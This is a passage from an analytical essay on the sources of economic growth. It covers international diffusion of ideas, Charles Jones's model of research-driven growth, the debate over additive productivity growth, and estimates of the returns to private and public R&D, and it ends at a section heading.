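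Much of the growth in follower economies thus depends on research that other countries did earlier. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum estimated how much by studying where inventors take out patents. Inventors who pay for a patent in another country presumably expect people there to use the invention, so patents filed abroad show roughly where ideas travel. Their 1999 paper, *International Technology Diffusion*, combined these data with figures on research and productivity for the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. They estimated that research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research done at home, and that the United States and Japan together accounted for at least two-thirds of productivity growth in each of the five countries. In *Trade in Ideas* (1996), which covered a larger group of rich countries, they found that all except the United States got most of their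 productivity growth from ideas developed abroad.

These estimates assume that all countries eventually grow at the same rate, so they help explain how ideas sustain growth in rich countries but are of little use for estimating how fast a poor country can catch up. Patents also miss know-how that spreads through trade, foreign investment and migration. Even so, the results make it hard to credit a country's productivity growth to its own research spending, because countries that do little research still benefit from research elsewhere. The world as a whole has no outside research to draw on, but because inventions take time to reach poorer countries, some of today's catch-up growth comes from research done decades ago.

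## What innovation at the frontier adds

Catch-up ends when followers reach the frontier, so over very long periods world income per person can't grow faster than frontier income. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, which doubles it every 35 years. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has argued for two decades that this steady rate is misleading, because most American growth since 1950 came from sources that must run out.

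### How ideas turn into growth

His argument starts from a difference between ideas and machines. Giving a million workers a better computer takes a million computers, but programmers write a spreadsheet program only once, and any number of workers can then use it. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Because of it, output per person depends on the total stock of ideas but on the number of machines per worker.

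Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, describes the production of ideas with one equation:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, $\dot A/A$ its growth rate and *R* the number of researchers. For simplicity, *A* is measured so that doubling it doubles output per worker once investment has caught up. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by only about 41%.

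The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 3 and researchers never duplicate each other's work, after *A* doubles it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Jones takes his estimates of *β* from a study he wrote with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which compared research effort with productivity growth. They put *β* at about 3 for the American economy and at 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. For computer chips it was only 0.2, although keeping chips improving at the same pace took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period they studied as in the early 1970s.

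The growth rate of *A* stays constant only if the rise in $R^{\lambda}$ exactly offsets the fall in $A^{-\beta}$. Writing $g_R$ for the growth rate of the research workforce, that condition is $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, or

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R = \gamma\, g_R$$

With *γ* at one-third, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year raises output per person by 1% a year. In the long run the research workforce can't grow faster than the whole workforce, because otherwise everyone would eventually be a researcher. Long-run growth in output per person is therefore *γn*, where *n* is the population growth rate. If *n* is 1%, output per person grows by a third of a percent a year and takes about 210 years to double.

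Because ideas cross borders, this relation applies to the combined population of all the countries whose researchers extend the frontier, not to each country separately. If that population started to shrink and the number of researchers shrank with it, the stock of ideas would approach a fixed limit and income per person would stop growing.

### Three accounts of American growth

In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) used this model to explain growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 1993. He assumed that only researchers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain extended the frontier. Their number grew by 4.8% a year, while total employment in the five countries grew by 1.2%. Research intensity, the share of workers who do research, therefore rose by 3.6% a year and more than quadrupled.

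*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) extended the calculation to 2007, and the 2021 paper added a rough allowance for better allocation of talent. All three accounts use the capital–output form of growth accounting. The table shows how many percentage points a year each source contributed to growth, with its share of growth in brackets where the paper states the two together.

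| Source of growth | Jones, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to explain | 2.0 (output per hour) | 2.0 (output per hour) | 2.0 (output per person) |
| Capital relative to output | 0.09 (4%) | about 0 | 0 |
| Schooling | 0.63 (32%) | 0.4 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | – | – | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | – | – | 0.3 |
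| Rising research intensity | 0.97 (49%) | 1.2 (58%) | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.32 (16%) | 0.4 (21%) | 0.3 |

The schooling figure in the 2002 account can be reproduced from the average schooling of American adults, which rose from about 8.5 years in 1950 to 12.5 in 1993. At 7% more output per extra year, those four years add 28% over 43 years, or a little over 0.6 percentage points a year. Fernald and Jones get a smaller figure because they use an index of workers' skills that grows more slowly.

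Each account reaches its figure for research intensity differently. In 2002 Jones chose the value of *γ*, 0.27, that made the contributions add up to 2%. Fernald and Jones divided productivity growth of 1.61% by growth of 4.2% in the research workforce, which gives 0.38. In 2021 Jones set *γ* at one-third, assumed that the workforce grew by 1% a year, and worked out how fast research intensity must have risen to explain the rest. He got 2% a year, well below the 3.6% he had measured for the five countries. The 0.7 points in the last column are therefore a remainder and don't come from counting researchers. In the same paper he writes that rising research intensity explains "perhaps 45 percent" of growth, although 0.7 out of 2.0 is 35%.

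The 0.3 points for talent come from Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Jones and Peter Klenow, who estimated that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans raised growth in output per worker by that much between 1960 and 2010. Jones says this part of the account is uncertain. Another study found that American manufacturers had become worse at allocating resources, though at least two-thirds of the decline may be measurement error.

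Official counts of researchers are an unreliable basis for these estimates. They leave out people without the equivalent of a four-year degree, which probably excluded the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, and they leave out most of the work of starting a company. Research has also become more formal, so some of the measured increase may be work that people used to do without the title. When Jones assumed that true research intensity had risen only half as fast as measured, population growth's share rose from 16% to 25%, and schooling and research intensity still accounted for 75%. In a separate calculation that let growth rates vary, he tried values of *γ* from 0.05 to 0.33, and population's share ranged from 3% to 20%.

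The exact split between research intensity and population is uncertain, but in all three accounts about four-fifths of growth comes from something other than population.

### Why much of post-war growth counts as temporary

Like schooling, research intensity has a ceiling, because no more than 100% of workers can be researchers. Discrimination cannot fall below zero. Increases in schooling and research intensity and declines in discrimination permanently raise the level of income, but they raise its growth rate only while they are under way. Jones repeated this conclusion at the Jackson Hole Symposium in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023).

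Jones argues that American growth could stay steady for so long on temporary sources because schooling and research intensity themselves rose steadily. He compares this to an economy that invests a larger share of its income every year. Its income could grow at a constant rate well above the long-run one, and no one could tell from the income figures that the rate couldn't last. Growth would slow only when the investment share stopped rising.

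A numerical case from the 2002 paper shows how fast the slowdown could be. Productivity starts out growing by 1.46% a year, its 1950–1993 average. Research intensity then stops rising, so the research workforce grows only as fast as the population, at 1% a year. Jones takes *γ* to be 0.2 and *λ* to be 1, which makes *β* equal to 5. If *x* is the growth rate of *A*, the ideas equation implies

$$\frac{\dot x}{x} = \lambda n - \beta x$$

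At the start the right-hand side is 1% − 5 × 1.46% = −6.3%, so the growth rate falls by about a sixteenth of itself in the first year, from 1.46% to about 1.37%. It keeps falling, more and more slowly, until *x* reaches 0.2%. The full path is

$$\frac{1}{x_t} = \frac{\beta}{\lambda n} + \left(\frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{\beta}{\lambda n}\right)e^{-\lambda n t}$$

The table works this out for Jones's case and for *γ* at one-third, the value in his later paper.

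| Years after research intensity stops rising | Productivity growth, *γ* = 0.2 | Productivity growth, *γ* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46% | 1.46% |
| 10 | 0.91% | 1.10% |
| 25 | 0.61% | 0.84% |
| 50 | 0.42% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 0.29% | 0.47% |
| Eventual limit | 0.20% | 0.33% |

If research intensity had stopped rising in 1950, productivity in Jones's case would have been 32% below its trend by 2000. With *γ* at one-third, the shortfall is about 25%. The shortfall is smaller if researchers duplicate more of one another's work, because the growth rate then adjusts more slowly. With *λ* at one-quarter and *γ* at 0.2, Jones finds a shortfall of 17%.

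Slower growth at the frontier would also slow the world economy. If frontier growth fell by one percentage point while catch-up and population growth continued at their pace since 2000, the world's doubling time, measured with purchasing-power weights, would rise from 20 years to about 28.

How soon this happens depends on which temporary source ends first. Schooling rose from around seven years for Americans born in the 1880s to almost fourteen for those born in the 1970s, but it has not risen for later cohorts. The share of workers doing research could keep rising for much longer, since by the official definition it was less than 1% in the five leading countries in 1993. If it kept rising at 3.6% a year, it would take more than sixty years to reach 10%.

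The research workforce has been growing more slowly. In the OECD countries it grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% from 2003 to 2018. In the United States the rate fell from 3.4% to 2.1%. In the model, a permanent slowdown of this size would eventually lower growth in output per person by about a third. Including researchers in China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, because the combined workforce grew by 3.2% a year before 2003 and 3.0% after. Jones doesn't know how much weight to give Chinese research, because some of it helps China catch up rather than extending the frontier.

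Many more people could also become researchers. Jones estimates that if development in China, India and elsewhere multiplied the world's researchers by three to seven, American growth might be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher for a century. He cites an estimate that removing the barriers that keep women out of invention could add up to 0.3 points. Jones also gives a historical reason to be cautious about predicting a slowdown. Much American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising ratio of capital to output, but growth didn't slow when that rise ended, because schooling and research took over as sources of growth.

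The model's largest assumption is that *β* will stay the same. Fernald and Jones point out that past discoveries reveal little about how hard the next ones will be. Ideas might run out, come in waves, or become easier to find after some point. They also consider that machines might replace some human labour, which could raise growth.

### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, challenged the more basic assumption that productivity tends to grow by a constant percentage. He argued that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the claim more formally in *Is Growth Additive?*. Callum Jones, of the Federal Reserve Board, is a different economist from Charles Jones.

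The two hypotheses are easy to write down. In the exponential model, productivity next year is this year's level times 1 + *g*, plus noise. In the additive model it is this year's level plus *b*, plus noise:

$$A_{t} = A_{t-1}(1+g_t)\times\text{noise} \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_{t} = A_{t-1} + b_t + \text{noise}$$

Both *g* and *b* can drift over time, so neither model has to assume that the trend never changes.

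The test uses American productivity from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–1946. At each date, Callum Jones and colleagues estimated the current trend from the data up to that date and forecast productivity ten years ahead. They then scored each model by the probability it had given to the actual outcome. They started with 90% confidence in the exponential model and updated it as the scores accumulated, using a formula that reduces the effect of any single period.

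The scores barely distinguish the models before the 1960s. The weight on the additive model begins to rise in the 1970s, and since about 1980 it has been close to 100%, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The additive model's average squared forecast error over ten years is less than half the exponential model's. In a simpler version of the test, both models are fitted to 1947–1983 and extended to 2019. Actual productivity ended up far below the exponential forecast and close to the additive model's straight line.

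On the straight line, productivity rises each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. At that pace it doubled in forty years, by 1987, and the next doubling will take eighty. Doubling from a level *A* takes *A/b* years, where *b* is the constant annual increase, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Any single doubling time for frontier productivity would then be correct at only one moment.

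Output per hour follows a gentler version of this pattern, because higher productivity also brings more investment. If capital's share of income is one-third and the ratio of capital to output stays constant, output per hour is proportional to $A^{1.5}$. The table extends the straight line under these assumptions.

| Year | Productivity (1947 = 1) | Productivity growth | Growth in output per hour | Doubling time of output per hour at that rate |
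|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 18 years |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 1.9% | 37 years |
| 2026 | 3.0 | 0.84% | 1.3% | 55 years |
| 2067 | 4.0 | 0.63% | 0.9% | 74 years |

World output could still double at a steady pace for a time if catch-up or population growth made up the difference, but both are limited too.

### Objections to the additive model

Critics of Philippon's 2022 paper replied that the result depends more on how each model treats noise than on the shape of growth, and that exponential growth fits better over longer periods in a fair comparison. In the 2026 paper's exponential model, a typical yearly shock is 3.2% of productivity at every date. In its additive model, the shock is fixed in absolute terms, so it falls from 6.9% of productivity in 1890 to a little under 1% today, when productivity is roughly eight times higher. If the economy simply became more stable,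 the additive model would fit better because its shocks shrink relative to productivity.

Callum Jones and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they compared only the models' central forecasts, ignoring the uncertainty around them, the additive model still had much smaller errors. The result also held when they let the size of the shocks differ between four periods.

The objection about longer periods is harder to dismiss. Measured against the 1890 level, yearly increments were about 0.02 until the 1930s and around 0.07 from 1950 onward. Philippon also found changes in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. Over a long period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before, looks like a curve that bends upward. The additive model can't predict when the slope will next change, so it is best read as a description of the period since about 1930.

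International evidence supports the additive model less strongly than it seems to. Callum Jones and colleagues applied the same models to 23 countries from 1950 to 2022, and the additive model had smaller forecast errors in all but one (Ireland according to their text, Greece according to their table of errors). But most of these countries were catching up with the United States in the early decades. Catch-up growth is fast at first and slows as the gap closes, so it would favour the additive model even if frontier productivity grew exponentially. Productivity also rose in roughly straight lines in South Korea and Taiwan, while the evidence for China is ambiguous.

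*Is Growth Additive?* also reports that professional forecasters' long-range projections for American productivity resemble the additive model's. This is weak support for the model, because a forecaster who believes in exponential growth would also lower the projected rate after years of disappointing figures. The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version claims only that American growth is "conditionally additive" and that international data are consistent with this.

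The additive model also leaves a puzzle about the ideas equation. The number of researchers in the five leading countries rose about eightfold between 1950 and 1993, yet the yearly increment in American productivity hardly changed. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their finding doesn't explain why.

### The frontier's record since 1948

Neither theory explains the post-war swings in American productivity well. The table combines shorter periods from the private-business growth accounts in Charles Jones's 2016 survey and compares them with the additive trend.

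| Period | Output per hour, % a year | Contribution of productivity, points | Output per hour on the additive trend, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The research workforce kept growing through the slump of 1973–1995, so the ideas equation doesn't explain why productivity's contribution fell by three-quarters. Jones notes that economists still debate the causes. The additive trend fits the overall decline but not the revival after 1995, when computers and the internet spread through American business. That revival explains the dip in the additive model's weight in the 2000s.

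These swings make it hard to conclude much from a few good years. On the additive trend, American total factor productivity would grow by about 0.8% in 2026 and output per hour by about 1.3%. The typical yearly shock is about as large as the productivity trend, so productivity growth of 1.7% in a single year would be unremarkable. Productivity growth fell back even after the revival of 1995–2007.

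## How much frontier productivity growth comes from organized research

In his growth accounts, Charles Jones attributes between half and four-fifths of American growth since 1950 to a growing research workforce. He calculates this share partly by subtraction, so it includes any source of growth he leaves out. Other economists estimate the returns to research spending, and their results range from about a seventh of the growth in American output per hour to all of it. Much of this range comes from differences in which spending they count and how quickly they assume new knowledge loses its value.

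### Research as a capital stock

Zvi Griliches, an economist at Harvard, treated research much as growth accounting treats machinery. Spending on research and development (R&D) adds to a stock of knowledge, and part of the stock goes out of date each year. If *Z* is the stock, *X* a year's spending and *δ* the rate of depreciation, then

$$Z_t = (1-\delta)\,Z_{t-1} + X_t$$

If one more dollar in the research stock *Z* raises yearly output *Y* by *ρ* dollars, research adds $\rho\,\Delta Z/Y$ to the growth rate of output, where $\Delta Z$ is the yearly increase in the stock. For example, if the stock is worth 15% of output, grows by 4% a year and has a return *ρ* of 30%, research adds 0.15 × 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.18 percentage points a year.

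The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official American productivity figures, splits research's contribution in two. National accounts treat research as an asset, so a firm's return on its own research appears in capital deepening. The benefit to other firms, called a spillover, appears in total factor productivity. According to the Bureau's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the research stock it uses for spillovers is larger than the asset in the national accounts, because knowledge takes time to reach other firms and stays useful to them for longer.

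The table gives the results from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) for private business outside farming. Growth rates are in percent a year and contributions in percentage points.

| Period | Output per hour | Research as an asset | Total factor productivity | Research spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
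| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1987–2024 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Over the whole period, research spillovers make up a little over a fifth of total factor productivity growth. Together with research's contribution as an asset, they account for 0.3 of the 2.0 points of growth in output per hour. Rounding matters with numbers this small. The asset contribution works out at 0.15 points a year in an index that FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* reprints from the Bureau, and that would bring the total nearer to 0.35.

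These estimates depend heavily on the rate of return to research, which the Bureau assumes. In accounts for the whole economy it has used 30% for private research and 10% for public research, on the grounds that some public research has no commercial use or doesn't affect measured output. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) cites a survey of firm and industry studies of private research that typically found returns of 20–30%, with some as high as 75%. It also cites an estimate of 55% by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, who used changes in research tax incentives and counted benefits to other firms. Using 55% instead of 30% nearly doubles research's contribution.

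Comparisons between firms probably miss some of the benefit of research. A firm's productivity may depend on basic research done decades earlier in a distant field, and a regression can pick up only the links the economist thought to include. The Bureau's spillover figures also cover only research private firms pay for.

Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel argued that firms also invest when they write software, design products, build brands, train staff or reorganize the business, because they pay now in order to earn more later. Counting this spending as investment raises both measured output and measured capital, and shifts part of growth from total factor productivity to capital deepening. The Bureau's accounts include some of this investment. Software and artistic works such as films added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1987–2024, slightly more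 than research did as an asset.

### Crediting all growth to innovation spending

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), by Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Lawrence Summers, avoids tracing spillovers by using only national totals. National research spending includes failed projects, and national income already nets out sales that one firm wins from another.

Suppose a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes with the same projects. It saves a year's innovation spending, which is a share *x/y* of income. But every later advance arrives a year late, so income in each future year is lower by *g*, a year's growth. At a discount rate of *r*, a permanent loss of *g* has a present value of *g/r*. The benefit of a dollar spent on innovation is therefore

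$$B = \frac{g/r}{x/y}$$

American income per person grows by about 1.8% a year in the long run, and R&D has averaged 2.7% of output. With a discount rate of 5%, the benefit-cost ratio *B* is (0.018/0.05)/0.027 = 13.3, so each dollar of research brings $13.30 of benefits. Benefits would equal costs at a discount rate of 0.018/0.027, or 67%, which is the yearly return on research.

The formula takes research's share of growth as given. In this calculation, income per person would stop growing if research stopped for good. The 67% return is therefore an upper bound, since growth from any other source would lower it. If half of growth would have happened without innovation spending, the return is 33%.

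Jones and Summers tried several broader definitions of cost, along with delays between research and its benefits. The table shows how much each change alone moves the result.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Research causes all growth at once | $13.30 | 67% |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 | 20% |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
| Capital deepening produces a third of growth | $8.90 | 44% |
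| Costs include private net investment (4.0% of output) | $5.30 | 27% |
| Costs include all capital deepening (6.3% of output) | $4.00 | 20% |

The 6.5-year delay is an average over different kinds of R&D. About 63% of American R&D spending goes to developing products, which usually reach the market within a few years. Another 20% goes to applied research and 17% to basic research, which may take twenty years to affect productivity. The two rows on investment costs apply if new ideas work only when firms build them into new equipment, as with a better microprocessor.

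Adding up costs also gives a rough way to divide up growth. If every dollar of investment in new methods earned the same return, research's share of growth would equal its share of the cost. That share is 2.7 out of 6.7, or 40%, with private net investment included, and 2.7 out of 9.0, or 30%, with all capital deepening. Research would then add between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth. In a Eurostat survey that Jones and Summers cite, firms in 28 countries likewise reported that research was only part of their innovation spending, at 55%, with the rest going mainly to equipment, machinery and software. None of these measures includes the cost of longer schooling, to which growth accounts attribute a large part of post-war growth.

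Some corrections raise the return. If inflation statistics miss 0.65 percentage points of quality improvement a year, the benefit rises to $18.10 per dollar. Counting longer lives would raise it further, since much research aims to improve health and GDP includes little of that gain. Jones and Summers conservatively put the return at about $5 per dollar, and think $10 or $20 is easily possible.

Their international results are less reliable. For the OECD countries together they get $31.80 per dollar, because they assume that income per person has grown 3.5% a year since 2000. The IMF puts average growth in the total output of advanced economies at only 1.3% a year in 2008–2017, so the 3.5% probably includes inflation. Part of it also comes from poorer members catching up.

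### How fast knowledge loses its value

The Bureau's 0.3 points and the 1.8 points that Jones and Summers assume are further apart than their underlying rates of return. Depreciation explains much of the difference, because the Bureau's capital-stock method counts only spending beyond what replaces obsolete knowledge as adding to growth, while the formula of Jones and Summers treats every dollar as raising productivity permanently.

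The table shows research's yearly contribution to growth, in percentage points, if spending is 2.7% of output and the stock grows by 4% a year.

| Return on the stock | No depreciation | 5% a year | 16% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 55% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 67% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The American national accounts depreciate government research at about 16% a year. At that rate, four-fifths of research spending goes to replacing old knowledge, and research explains only a fifth of growth even if its return is 67%.

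Jones and Summers make a good case that knowledge does not depreciate this fast for society as a whole. When a better program replaces an older one, the older program's owner loses income, but users keep the earlier productivity gain and add the new one. Some knowledge loses its social value, as when pests overcome a resistant crop variety or a virus mutates past a vaccine. The right rate is probably between zero and 16%, but nobody has measured it well, and research's estimated contribution can vary by a factor of five within that range.

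### Shocks to public funding

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a total for all research can't show whether government money does better or worse than private money. Several recent studies examine public funding directly. Comparing years of high and low spending would mislead, because governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well or when promising technology is already on the way.

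Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major change since the Second World War in the research funding Congress gave the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and their predecessors. They classified the changes by motive to find those not made in response to the economy, and followed productivity for fifteen years after each one.

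When non-defence funding raised government research capital by 1%, business productivity was about 0.2% higher after eight to fifteen years. Patents, science doctorates and the number of researchers rose as well. State and local governments also built more schools, roads and water systems after these increases, which raises productivity too. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted that effect using other economists' estimates for infrastructure, and found that a 1% rise in government research capital raises productivity by 0.11%. This capital is worth about 6% of output, so the yearly return is 0.11 divided by 0.06, or roughly 185%. The return ranges from 140% to 210% across their specifications.

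The table shows their middle estimates of what this research added to productivity growth in American business, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Total factor productivity | Government research | Share | Public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1969 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 24% | 0.33 |
| 1970–1989 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 26% | 0.19 |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 17% | 0.19 |
| 2010–2021 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 22% | 0.09 |

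Government research accounts for about a fifth of productivity growth since World War II. Slower growth in that research explains about 0.23 percentage points of the one-percentage-point fall in productivity growth after the 1960s.

The precision of these estimates depends on including the space race. Without the late 1950s and early 1960s, the result is only marginally significant. Leaving out NASA's funding gives nearly the same central estimate but a wider margin of error, which includes zero in one specification. The estimate of 0.11 also depends on the depreciation rate. It rises to 0.18 with no depreciation and falls to 0.09 with twice the official rate. The first version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper put the return at 150–300% and research's share at about a quarter.

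Their results for defence research are inconclusive, with estimates ranging from a small negative effect to a positive one larger than that of civilian research. The growth accounts above set the contribution of defence research at zero. It may add little to productivity because much of it is secret and most of the money goes on developing particular weapons. But its benefits may also take longer than fifteen years to appear, in which case the one-fifth figure is too low.

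Fieldhouse and Mertens also checked their result against Jones and Summers's 67% average return on R&D. Non-defence government research makes up 21% of all R&D spending, and private research 55%. If non-defence government research returns 171%, their baseline, and defence research returns nothing, private research must return 56% for the average to be 67%. That is almost exactly the estimate of Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 67% assumes that research causes all growth. If research caused three-quarters of growth, the same calculation would put the private return at about 26%, near the Bureau's assumption.

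Arnaud Dyèvre, then at the London School of Economics, reached a similar conclusion from data on individual firms in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2023). He matched 3.1 million patents to about 10,000 listed American firms between 1950 and 2020, and measured how closely each firm's technologies overlapped with those of each federal agency. He then used events such as wars, the space race and the 1973 oil crisis, which changed agencies' budgets for reasons unrelated to any one firm. To compare public with private research, he also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so luck partly determines which inventions receive patents.

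Dyèvre found that spillovers from public research raise firms' productivity two to three times as much as spillovers from private research. Publicly funded patents were more than twice as likely as private ones to build on scientific publications, and small firms cited them disproportionately often. His model attributes about a third of the fall in American productivity growth since 1950 to the decline in public research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens put the share at a fifth to a quarter. The model's share deserves less weight than the firm-level result because it stayed at a third even when the estimate behind it changed. An earlier draft (Dyèvre 2024) estimated that a 1% fall in public spillovers lowers productivity growth by 0.17%, and the later range is 0.03–0.08%. The study also covers only listed firms, which produce less than half of American output.

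Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, looked at who funded and who owned each patent. Government-funded, privately owned patents make up about 2% of the total but explain roughly 20% of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and output. *Where Do Technology Shocks Come From*, also by Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, reports the same result. The 20% refers to fluctuations around average growth, so these patents could account for much more or much less than a fifth of the average itself.

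A country's research also raises productivity abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, used the record of congressional funding to estimate the effects on 69 foreign economies from 1980 to 2019. An increase in funding equal to 1% of the federal research stock raised foreign productivity by about 1% after twelve years. The effect peaked at 1.8% in countries outside the OECD and 0.7% in OECD countries. They think poorer countries gained through imported machinery, open scientific publications and skipping older technology, as when mobile phones arrived before landlines. They estimate that the world's return on American civilian research is about twice the domestic return. Growth accounting for a single country therefore misses a large part of what its research achieves, as well as what it gains from research abroad.

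The Bureau counts spillovers from research that firms pay for, and Fieldhouse and Mertens count research that government pays for, so the two estimates can be added together. Since about 1990, private spillovers have added 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, and public research has added about 0.2. The total of 0.4 to 0.5 points is a little under half of that growth. Counting research as an asset adds another 0.15 points, which brings research's share of the growth in output per hour to a little over a quarter. The share is about 40% in the capital–output form of growth accounting, which also includes the investment that research brings about. The sum leaves out foreign research and any benefit from defence research, and it uses the Bureau's assumed returns, so it could easily be too low.

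### Productivity growth that needs no research

The Bureau describes total factor productivity as the joint effect of technological change, efficiency, economies of scale, the movement of resources between firms, and other factors.

Workers and managers become faster at a task by repeating it, which economists call learning by doing. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubled. The Horndal ironworks in Sweden is an especially clear case because output per hour rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years without significant new investment.

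Jones and Summers accept that such gains can be large but argue that most of them depend on an earlier innovation. A factory can't learn to build an aircraft that nobody has designed. On that view, learning is a delayed return on research and belongs with the lags in the table above. The Horndal gains don't fit this view, and Jones and Summers concede that it is hard to say how much growth resembles them. They suggest assuming that half of all growth needed no investment, in which case spending on innovation would still repay its cost.

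Better management also raises output from the same workers and machines. When Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had consultants teach standard management practices to a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants, productivity there rose by 17% in the first year. But Indian textile plants are far from the frontier. Better management can keep raising frontier productivity only if practices at frontier firms keep improving.

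Average productivity also rises when productive firms expand and others close. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that in American retailing during the 1990s nearly all the growth in output per worker came from productive new shops replacing less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains that relied on computers to manage stock. Some of what looks like reallocation is therefore how research reaches customers.

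Lower barriers to talent also contribute. According to Hsieh, Hurst, Charles Jones and Klenow, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men in 1960, and 62% were in 2010. There is little reason to think that talent for medicine or law is concentrated in white men, so many people had been working in jobs that suited them badly. The four economists modelled how people choose occupations when they face barriers to acquiring skills and to getting hired and paid, and estimated that falling barriers explain 20–40% of the growth in market output per person over those fifty years. This is more than the 0.3 points a year in Charles Jones's growth accounts, partly because output per person also rises when more women take paid work. Research benefited too, because some of the people who gained from lower barriers became scientists.

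Finally, many inventions come from people outside research departments, such as product users and founders of new companies. American businesses with one to four employees did only $4.8 billion of formal research in 2016. Venture capital, which funds many of the more ambitious new companies, has averaged less than 0.3% of output since 1995. Including it lowers the return that Jones and Summers calculate by about a tenth. These amounts are small because they include only spending, not inventors' unpaid time.

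### Growth before company laboratories

The United States had almost no company laboratories before 1900. Thomas Edison opened his at Menlo Park in 1876, and General Electric set up the best-known early corporate laboratory in 1900. Universities, German dye companies and the state agricultural stations that Congress began to fund in 1887 also did organized research, but on a small scale. Even in 1940, the United States spent only about $345 million on research, or a third of 1% of output.

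American incomes still grew steadily. In Maddison's estimates, output per person rose by 1.5% a year from 1820 to 1900, by 1.3% from 1900 to 1940 (1.8% if the period ends in 1929, before the Depression), and by 2.1% from 1950 to 2001. Even at the full 67% return of Jones and Summers, spending a third of 1% of output on research would have added only about 0.2 points a year before 1940, so more than a point of yearly growth came from something else. If those other sources had kept adding 1.5 points a year after 1950, research would account for at most the remaining 0.6 points, or 30% of post-war growth.

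Output per person is an imperfect guide to productivity, though, because much of the nineteenth-century growth came from building up capital, and hours of work changed as well. Estimates of total factor productivity growth for the early decades differ. The series behind the additive model, which Callum Jones and colleagues used, implies growth of roughly 1.5% a year between 1890 and 1930, about the same as since 1950. Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern, estimates only about 0.5% a year in 1890–1920, 1.9% in 1920–1970 and 0.6% after that.

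Gordon's figures suggest that research could have contributed much more to growth in the middle of the twentieth century, when laboratories spread. American manufacturers employed about 2,800 scientists and engineers in their laboratories in 1921 and nearly 28,000 in 1940. But his figures are hard to reconcile with the view that research produced most growth since 1970, because productivity has grown barely faster since then than it did before 1920, although research has averaged about eight times its 1940 share of output.

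One explanation is that ideas have become harder to find, as in Charles Jones's model, so it now takes laboratories just to keep up the pace that mechanics and lone inventors once managed. Individuals received most American patents until around 1930. As companies hired inventors, growth accounts began to attribute improvements to research, though people would have made some of them anyway. The post-war economy also gained from longer schooling and lower barriers to talent, which could explain the additional 0.6 points on their own.

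The historical record can't show how much growth would have continued after 1950 without organized research. But it is hard to accept that research accounted for as much as four-fifths of growth, because the sources that had raised American incomes for more than a century would have had to largely disappear just as laboratories spread. A share between a quarter and a half doesn't require that coincidence, and it agrees with the direct estimates for private and public research.

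## How much of one world doubling organized research explains

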